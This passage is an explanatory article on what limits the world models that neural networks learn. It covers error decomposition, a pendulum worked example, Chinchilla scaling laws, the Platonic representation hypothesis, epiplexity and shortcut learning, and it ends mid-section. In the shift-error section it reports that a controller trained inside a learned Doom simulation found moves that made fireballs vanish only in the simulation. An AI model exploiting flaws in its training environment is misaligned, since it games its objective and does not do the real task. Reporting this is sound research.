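# What limits the world models that neural networks learn: computing power, training methods and the breadth of training data

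## What a learned world model is and where its errors come from

In machine learning, a world model is the part of a trained system that represents the states of its environment and how those states change. A neural network that learns to predict the next frame of a driving video may learn to represent where the road is and how fast the car is moving, even though neither was labelled in its data. Researchers disagree about how accurate such models are and what limits their accuracy. These questions matter most out of distribution, meaning in situations that were absent or very rare in the training data, because a network's past success is a poor guide to how well it will predict there.

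### Networks, training and training data

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a prediction of the next image. The computation runs through layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a list of offsets b and applies a fixed non-linear function ρ:

new z = ρ(Az + b)

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as a chain of such layers. The entries of every A and b are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The intermediate lists z are the network's internal activity, and any encoding of the environment's state appears in them.

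Training starts from arbitrary parameters and an objective, a quantity to minimise, such as the average squared error of the predictions. Gradient descent works out how steeply the objective rises or falls with each parameter w, then moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new w = w − η × slope

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Suppose a network's only parameter, w, is its prediction of a pendulum's period, and w is 2.0 seconds when the measured period is 2.2. The squared error has slope 2 × (2.0 − 2.2) = −0.4, so with η = 0.1 the step moves w to 2.04. Training a large network adjusts millions of parameters or more in this way, usually estimating the slope from a few random examples at a time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the network, and inference compute is the number used to run it once trained.

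The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training data come, and how often each occurs. For *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 runs of a car-racing game in which the driver acted at random. Their training distribution therefore consisted of situations that random driving produces, with little skilled driving.

### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" covers a code for states and a rule for transitions. The code is a pattern of activity inside the network from which one can read the current state, such as a car being left of the centre line. The rule gives the state that follows. For example, if the car steers right, it will be back on the line in half a second.

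In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to neural networks, with one network predicting how the environment would respond to the actions of another. Thrun, Möller and Linden also used the term "world model" in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), for a model they built by gradient descent and used to plan actions.

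Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system has both parts, and their results suggest what each contributes. One network compressed each frame of the racing game into a code of 32 numbers. Another predicted the next code from the current code, the driver's action and a memory of earlier frames. A controller with only 867 parameters then steered the car. When it received only the code, it averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners. When it also received the predictive network's memory, it averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game.

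Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that the network represent states, and leave the effects of actions to later work. On their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity gives the same answer as a simple description of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal activity gives its position on a floor plan of the real living room. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) requires more, because planning needs both a representation of states and a model of how they change. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broad definition that accepts structure, state or dynamics. The broad usage is convenient, but it can hide cases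 where a network represents the current state correctly and still predicts the next one wrongly. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, treats that possibility as separate from whether the network represents the state at all.

### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is prediction error, the network's average error on data set aside before training. It doesn't measure how the network gets its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. Its error is zero, but it contains nothing that one would want to call a model of the game. A network can also have a low average error while failing to represent part of its environment. In one of Vakalis's simulated environments, a number that governed how each episode unfolded could be recovered from the training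 data, but tracking it would have improved the network's objective by only about 0.3%. When the network was trained only to predict the next step, Vakalis could not find the number at any of the internal locations tested. It appeared once the network also had to predict it explicitly.

To probe a network, a researcher records its internal activity on many inputs, then fits a simple predictor, often a linear one, to see whether it can recover a quantity such as the car's position from that activity. Even if it can, the quantity may have been just as easy to recover from the raw input. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of facts about countries and capitals, so a probe that finds geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the network worked it out. They therefore propose running the same kind of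 probe on the input and crediting the network only with what that probe cannot recover. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the quantity, since later layers may depend on a different part of the activity. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple predictor. Vakalis accordingly reports such failures as failures of the predictor.

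Interventions test whether a network uses the information it encodes. The researcher changes the internal activity while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as it should. In a well-known case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held the unit at zero, the network wrote negative text; when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. This shows that the unit affects the sentiment of the output, but not that it tracks sentiment accurately or controls the rest of the text, since the next character depends on more than this unit. An intervention that works on one kind of input may also fail on others. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose networks to have at most "local" world models, which operate only in some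 contexts. Experimenters have used probes and interventions most thoroughly on networks trained on the board game Othello. A newer test, the inductive bias probe, examines which rules a network falls back on when it learns a new task from few examples.

### Four sources of error

These measures show how large an error is. Finding the cause requires splitting it up. Classical learning theory recognised two sources, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extended it to cover training that stops short of the best fit. Let E(f) be the average error of a prediction rule f over the whole training distribution. Four rules matter:

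- f\*, the best rule possible;
- f_F, the best rule within the family F that the network can represent;
- f_n, the rule in F with the lowest error on the n training examples;
- f̂, the rule that training actually delivers.

The excess error, by which the trained network falls short of the best rule possible, is then a sum of three gaps:

E(f̂) − E(f\*) = (E(f_F) − E(f\*)) + (E(f_n) − E(f_F)) + (E(f̂) − E(f_n))

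The gap between f_F and f\* is the approximation error, which arises when the family does not contain the right rule. The gap between f_n and f_F is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample represents its distribution imperfectly. The gap between f̂ and f_n is the optimisation error, which arises when gradient descent stops early or converges to a poor solution. The sum of these errors does not include randomness that even f\* cannot predict.

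Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Bottou and Bousquet explain that a larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but also increase training time. The best compromise depends on whether the available examples or the computing time runs out first. If examples run out first, there is time to optimise almost perfectly. If time runs out first, less precise optimisation may reduce the total error, because the time saved is used to train on more examples.

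The penalty for large families has held up least well of any part of this account. Taken at face value, the classical trade-off implies that networks with far more parameters than examples should fail to learn, yet *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such networks need not generalise badly. One explanation, which Jiao and colleagues review, is that the size of the weights can limit a network's effective complexity even when their number does not.

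All three terms refer to the training distribution. A network in use may meet a different one, and that calls for a fourth term, the shift error:

shift error = excess error in use − excess error on the training distribution

Adding this term to the other three gives the excess error in use. The equation holds by definition, and the term can be negative if the conditions of use are easier. The equation is useful for separating failures that better fitting would fix from failures that appear only outside the training distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered the second kind when they trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulation of the game *Doom*. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish in the simulation, but these did not work in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller trained against a learned model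 tends to end up in states far from the training distribution, where the model is wrong. The controller's own behaviour caused the shift in this case, without any change in the game.

Compute, training method and data affect these four terms differently. More training compute reduces the optimisation error. It also allows larger networks and more training examples, which can reduce the approximation and estimation errors. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a network's error to its size, data or compute, describe the combined effect. More inference compute lets a network carry out a wider range of rules. Greater depth of data, meaning more, longer or more precise observations of each kind of situation, reduces the estimation error. Greater breadth of data, meaning more kinds of situation and more combinations of them, changes the training distribution itself and so reduces the shift.

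The training method affects a model's errors in several ways. It affects the optimisation error, and its objective defines which model counts as best. It also shapes the inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over all possible rules that might lie behind the data. Generalisation therefore depends on built-in assumptions that suit the world being learned, as Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out for learning algorithms in general.

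### A worked example: the pendulum

Suppose that a learner has to predict how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, and that its training data contain only swings of less than 10 degrees to either side. Over that range the period barely changes. Galileo took it to be constant. The exact period T grows with the angle θ of the swing, measured in radians:

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

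T₀ is the period for very small swings. At 10 degrees the true period exceeds T₀ by 0.19%, and at 90 degrees by 18%.

One learner can represent the period only as a constant, a second as a constant plus a multiple of θ, and a third as a constant plus a multiple of θ². Each finds its best fit by least squares, using perfect measurements spread evenly over the range. The table shows how far the period at 90 degrees exceeds T₀ in each fitted formula. The true figure is 18.0%.

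| Formula | Trained on swings up to 10° | Trained on swings up to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.06% | 5.6% |
| Constant plus a multiple of θ | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Constant plus a multiple of θ² | 15.4% | 17.4% |

The learner that can represent only a constant does best by predicting the average period of the swings in its data. A million more small swings would make that average more exact but leave the prediction for 90 degrees 18 percentage points too low, because the estimation error was already close to zero. The learner's typical error within the training range is about 0.06%, so it would do very well on a test of new small swings.

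More precise timing can help a more flexible learner, because the period depends slightly on angle even in small swings. If each timing is off by about 1%, this 0.19% effect is nearly invisible, and the learner with the θ² formula needs roughly 73,000 small swings to reduce the random error in its prediction at 90 degrees to one percentage point. If each timing is off by only 0.01%, seven or eight swings are enough. Precise or plentiful data can therefore make up for a narrow range of angles, but only if the learner has a suitable inductive bias. The formula with θ matches perfect small-swing data to within 0.03% of the period but still misses nearly all of the increase at 90 degrees. Even the θ² formula predicts an increase of only 15.4% there, because it leaves out the later terms of the series, the largest of which adds only about three parts in a million at 10 degrees.

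Training on wider swings helps most. With timings off by 1%, about half a dozen swings spread between 0 and 90 degrees fit the θ² formula as well as 73,000 narrow ones, and even the badly chosen θ formula comes within four points of the truth. A swing of 90 degrees is no longer out of distribution, so the shift error disappears and only ordinary fitting error remains. The constant is still inaccurate when trained on the wide range. It remains 12 points too low at 90 degrees and is now also about 6 points too high for small swings, which it predicted almost perfectly when trained on narrow ones.

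### Three views of the binding limit

A real network faces all of these limits at once, and researchers disagree about which one, if relaxed, would improve its world model most.

One view is that computing power is the main limit. With enough of it, large networks trained on existing data will find the rules behind those data, because the rules are the most economical way to predict them. Another view is that the training method is the main limit, since common objectives and architectures favour shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution without reflecting how the data arise. Quanta Magazine reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects world models to require an entirely new architecture. A third view is that the breadth of experience is the main limit. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai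 AI Laboratory, states a strong form of this view: the diversity of physical experience in the training data sets the ceiling on generalisation, while architecture and compute affect only how efficiently a system approaches it.

Each of the three is compatible with the other limits existing. The dispute is hard to settle from a single result. In the pendulum example, the same wrong prediction at 90 degrees could come from a formula that is too simple, timings that are too rough or swings that are too narrow. Telling these causes apart takes experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

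## The case that computing power sets the limit

The view that computing power is the main limit owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat the supply of computation as fixed build their own knowledge of the problem into their systems, but far more computation becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

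Sutton also advised against building simple versions of space, objects, other agents and symmetries into a system, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. He thought designers should build in only methods that can find good approximations to that complexity. On this view, a network should use compute to learn its world model.

### Scaling laws

Sutton argued from the history of the field, and measurements followed a year later. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's error falls predictably as its number of parameters grows, over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

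L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L is the loss, the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one in seven has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the randomness of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample in a finite number of steps. In the classical account, the second term is the approximation error, and the third combines the estimation and optimisation errors. The formula has no term for the shift error, because all the losses were measured on text of the same kind as the training text.

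The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and lowers the loss by 0.018. Doubling the tokens multiplies the third term by 0.82 and lowers the loss by 0.029. Either step doubles the training compute, which is roughly 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, however much compute is used.

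How a developer divides compute between model size and training data also matters. An earlier model, Gopher, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan's results had suggested that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by the same factor. "More compute" in this literature therefore includes more data, and the formula assumes a continuing supply of fresh text from the same source.

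The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. Their refitted formula has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. They also found that the published constants had too few digits. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13%.

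| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data and training | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the tokens | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss from doubling both | 0.046 | 0.034 |

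Correcting the constants barely changes the predicted loss, but it shrinks the part that more compute could remove by over a third, from 0.247 to 0.157. That figure is uncertain because the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03. The corrected constants also imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. At the best ratio, the removable part is proportional to compute to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times as much compute.

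As of 2026, the general form of these laws has held up better than any particular set of constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance on dividing compute. Predicting losses far beyond the fitted range is harder. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on a large set of training runs. The new formula roughly halves the error within the fitted range, but the two almost tie on the most distant predictions when both are fitted to the full set of runs. When both are fitted to a restricted set, the new formula's error on those predictions is about a sixth as large. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines a related difficulty, that quite different fits can describe the same runs about equally well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20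 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

### How much a network can store

Computing power also limits how many parameters a network can have, and the number of parameters limits how much information it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate, and found that the networks could store at most about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

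At those rates a network of Chinchilla's size can store between 140 and 250 billion bits. A loss of 1.94 equals 2.8 bits per token, so recording all 1.4 trillion training tokens exactly would take about 3.9 trillion bits, even using the network's predictions to compress them. The network can store roughly 4 to 6% of that. This supports the expectation that large networks learn rules, since one rule that helps with a million examples takes less space than the examples do.

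The same constraint explains why networks leave out rare facts first. Suppose a fact takes b bits to store, matters for a fraction q of all tokens, and lowers the loss by s each time it matters. Storing it lowers the average loss by q × s. For example, a fact that lowers the loss by 5 units but matters only once in a billion tokens lowers the average by 0.000000005. A network with limited room does best by storing the facts with the highest q × s / b, so among facts with the same b and s, it should leave out the rarest.

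Gradient descent also has fewer chances to store rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. For a driving model, the equivalent of a rare fact might be how a lorry behaves as it sheds its load. A larger network can store more such cases, but only if they appear in its training data.

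### Do larger networks converge on one model?

A falling loss does not show what a network has learned. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that increasingly capable networks come to represent the world in the same way despite differences in architecture, objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either converge on a statistical model of the reality that produced both.

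Huh and colleagues give three reasons why size and breadth of training should cause this. A larger network can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Each training task rules out some solutions, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer left. Finally, they suggest that deep networks' tendency to find simple fits grows with size, which would keep a large network from using its extra capacity for a needlessly complicated solution.

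For an idealised world, they prove a version of the claim. Each event in this world appears in every medium as exactly one observation, with nothing lost. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. It turns each into a list of numbers, and under mild conditions the best lists satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The left side multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. On the right, P(a, b) is the probability that the two observations occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If pictures and words are just different names for the same events, these probabilities are the same for both, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on words arrive at the same similarities. But real media lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph, for example,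 cannot convey a belief in freedom of speech. The proof also covers only how often things occur together, and a world model that predicts the effects of actions needs more than that.

Huh and colleagues use pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they find the picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision network and the caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then count how many the two lists share. The better a language model predicts text, the more neighbours it shares with strong vision networks. The highest score is only 0.16 out of 1, or one to two shared neighbours in lists of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

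Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent trend comes from the measurements. On some measures, networks with wider layers score as more similar even when their contents are unrelated. Deeper networks gain too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more comparisons produce higher scores by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the score s after each shuffle. They took τ, a score that chance reaches only about 5% of the time, as the new zero:

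corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One widely used global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are. In a further test with video, the trend appeared only for the larger networks, as one would expect if small ones lack capacity.

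The global form of the hypothesis may still be right. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a global trend. However, in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds a similarity of 0.864 between untrained networks and only 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture rather than learning. The trained models agreed mostly in how they process their input, and agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

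Even if networks agree, they may not be accurate. Learners that fit a constant period to small pendulum swings all agree, but all are badly wrong about wide swings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that two networks can organise one set of inputs identically and differ on others, so any claim of convergence holds only for the distribution of inputs used to compare them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, yet finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how networks represent still images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly examined whether networks also converge on how actions change a state, which is the part of a world model that planning depends on.

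### Learnable structure depends on compute

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed theoretical case that computing power sets the limit. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how unpredictable data are to an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues instead consider a learner with a fixed amount of computing power, and divide the information in the data into structure the learner can extract and what appears random to it.

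Let X be a dataset, treated as random, and let T be the number of computing steps allowed. Consider every program P that can both assign a probability to any possible dataset and generate samples within T steps. Each gives a way of describing the data in two parts: first the program itself, which takes |P| bits, and then whatever the program fails to predict. The best program, P\*, makes the expected total as short as possible:

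P\* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E[…] means the average over possible datasets. The two parts of the shortest description define the two quantities:

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|, the structure that the learner can extract;
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], the part that still looks random.

A sequence of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Raising the computing budget T never lengthens the total description, because every program allowed before is still allowed, but it can change how the total divides between structure and randomness. The same dataset may therefore contain different learnable structure for two learners with different computing budgets.

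The extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the output a million, the output contains at most 128 bits of information in Shannon's theory, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for learners whose computing time grows only as a power of the length of the data, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output and the epiplexity is negligible. In a scaling law fitted to such strings, all of the loss would appear irreducible, even though a simple rule produced them. More examples would not help. A learner that could try all 2^128 seeds would find the rule, but that much computation is infeasible. The example therefore shows that a compute limit can exist, but not that larger networks will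 overcome it.

Real networks can handle a milder version. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once based on their own values and their neighbours'. They ran one called rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells, and trained a network to predict the result. The program that generates the data only has to apply the rule and delete some cells, but the network has to work out what the hidden cells were. It eventually reached the best possible loss, but the compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The data came from the same simple source throughout, and compute determined how soon the network could predict them.

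Chaotic systems are predictable in some respects and unpredictable in others. In the Lorenz equations, a standard example, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A fixed-precision simulation loses about 1.44 bits of information about the starting state every Lyapunov time, the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead. By then about 43 bits would be lost, more than the model's coarse description of the starting state contained. The model predicted no better with that description than without it, but it did learn roughly how often the system visits each part of its butterfly-shaped attractor, the region where its states eventually settle. A more powerful learner given the same description could not have predicted the outcome either, so the precision of the data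 sets a limit as well as compute.

In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A learner with ample compute can predict the grid far into the future by applying this short rule repeatedly. A learner with less compute has to rely on larger patterns, such as gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. It can learn to recognise gliders and learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program than the rule alone, so the epiplexity is higher for the learner with less compute.

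Finzi and colleagues observed this effect in another cellular automaton, rule 54, though they have not proved it for the Game of Life. One kind of network predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while another used extra computation at run time to write out intermediate states. With little compute, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step network gave the shorter description and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had found the simple rule. For world models, this is the most encouraging result for the compute view, because the exact rule works from any starting state, including those absent from training, whereas a catalogue of patterns works only for the patterns it lists. However, Finzi and colleagues consider such a switch uncommon. For natural data and realistic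 compute budgets, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, because simulating the world from basic physics would take far more computation than any learner could perform.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows that computation can produce a great deal of structure without human examples. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. With unlimited compute, the network would be unnecessary, because a short program could find perfect play by searching every continuation. With limited compute, the learner needs knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which AlphaZero's network acquires by playing against itself. This supports the claim that compute can sometimes replace collected data. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules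 of its world and could generate as many games as it needed, while robots and driving systems have no such simulator.

### Estimating epiplexity from loss curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler of their two methods compares the loss on each batch of data when the network first meets it with the loss of the finished network:

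epiplexity ≈ sum over all batches of (loss at first sight − final loss)

This quantity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Random data give almost no area, because the loss never falls. Very simple data give little, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. A long, slow decline gives a large area, because the network keeps learning structure in the data.

This method is a heuristic and tends to overestimate. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to transmit those samples. It is typically two to ten times slower and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. At equal compute, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in records of chess games and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random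 detail of individual pixels. They suggest that the greater structure in text helps explain why training on it improves so many other abilities.

Combined with the Chinchilla formula, the first method also shows where compute stops helping. For a fixed dataset of M tokens, epiplexity levels off as compute grows without limit:

S_∞ = (β / (1 − β)) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

D₀ is a constant equal to B^(1/β). With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for language, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of learnable structure. With Besiroglu's corrected constants, they contain about 70 billion. Even in this theory, compute is the limit only until the learner has extracted all of this structure. After that, more compute adds nothing, but doubling the dataset increases the learnable structure by 64% under the first set of constants.

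Epiplexity also leaves out the training process. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that measures the structure available in principle, regardless of how learning proceeds. A given training method may fail to find that structure, and in some scaling runs added size did not help. Epiplexity is also hard to train for directly because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither method of estimating it gives gradient descent a signal that takes little compute to produce for each batch.

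### Familiar loss and unfamiliar cases

Critics object that nearly all the evidence for scaling concerns average loss on familiar data, which is a poor guide to how networks handle unfamiliar cases. For example, an error about a rare fact that matters once in a billion tokens barely changes the average, however serious the error is when it occurs. Finzi and colleagues agree that two networks can reach the same loss on their training distributions and differ greatly in how well they handle new tasks.

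Defenders of scaling reply that larger models also improve on many tasks outside their training objective. Chinchilla was trained only to predict text, yet it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, over 7% better than Gopher. This shows that lower loss can accompany better performance on other tasks, but more compute can't explain the gain because both models used the same amount. Huh and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that those more closely aligned with a vision network scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Common-sense scores rose steadily with alignment, while mathematics scores stayed low before climbing steeply. However, the models differed in more than size, and their web training text may well have contained similar questions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about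 situations that are truly out of distribution, and new combinations of familiar elements are a separate problem.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that improvement might carry over to other tasks because a network that has had to learn more structure has more parts to reuse. They trained chess networks on the same games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final board, so the network could work out the board by following the moves. The second gave the final board first, so the network had to predict the moves that had led to it. The second format produced a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of network did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second format, despite their higher loss, were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task further from the original training.

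Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee such transfer. It measures how much structure a network has extracted, and a new task may need none of that structure. Huh and colleagues argue that scaling is sufficient for convergence, though not necessarily efficient. They conclude that larger models should make fewer false statements, but only if the training data are diverse enough and preserve enough information about the world. They also restrict the argument to systems that must do well at many tasks. They accept that a shortcut detached from reality may be more efficient for a system with one narrow purpose, in which case more compute does not push the network to abandon it.

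## The case that the training method sets the limit

Many different rules can fit the same data. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Tianren Zhang, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces the same four numbers and then 34. Similarly, many internal models bring a large network's training error to zero and differ only on inputs the network has not seen.

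On the view that the training method is the main limit, which model a network learns depends on the objective, the architecture (how the network's units connect and which functions they apply) and the optimiser (the rule that uses slopes to change the parameters). More parameters or longer training will not by themselves select the right model.

### Simplicity bias, shortcuts and grokking

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to settle on simple rules before complicated ones. A network with two weights in a row, whose output is a × b × x, shows how gradient descent produces it. Let u = ab be the combined weight and s the value that fits the data. If a and b start out small and equal, and the steps are small,

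rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, which is still close to zero. Suppose the network has one such pair for each of two unrelated features, a strong one with s = 1 and a weak one with s = 0.1, and both start at u = 0.001. The strong feature reaches half its final weight at time 3.5 and the weak one at time 23. For most of the time in between, the network's predictions use only the strong feature.

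This helps when the strongest pattern reflects how the data are produced, and leads to shortcuts when it does not. Suppose a network learns to predict whether the car in front will slow down, and in every training video the car's brake lights come on first. Once the network has learned a rule based on the lights, which fits the videos perfectly, its error is close to zero. The slopes for all other weights are then close to zero as well, so further training teaches it little about closing distances, and its predictions fail when the car in front has broken brake lights.

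Sometimes a network replaces a poor solution with a better one long after it has fitted the training data, which researchers call grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical case with division modulo 97, where 3 divided by 2 is 50 because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then reached 99% at around step 79,000.

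The usual explanation for grokking involves weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A network that memorises answers needs separate weights for each problem, whereas a general rule uses the same weights for all of them, and those weights can be smaller. Once the training error is almost zero, weight decay causes most of the remaining change in the weights and slowly moves the network towards the rule. Accuracy on new problems rises suddenly, but regular patterns build up inside the network well before then. Weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because some networks grok without it.

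Grokking also fits the compute view, because the network finds the rule after longer training. But the training method can greatly change how much longer. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. With weight decay also switched on, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps to grok, not counting the computation used to train the second network.

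### When simple rules recover the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, worked out conditions under which a preference for simplicity leads to the right model. They assume that hidden variables z, such as the positions of objects, produce the observations x through an unknown function that loses no information. A network has learned the world model if its internal code Φ satisfies

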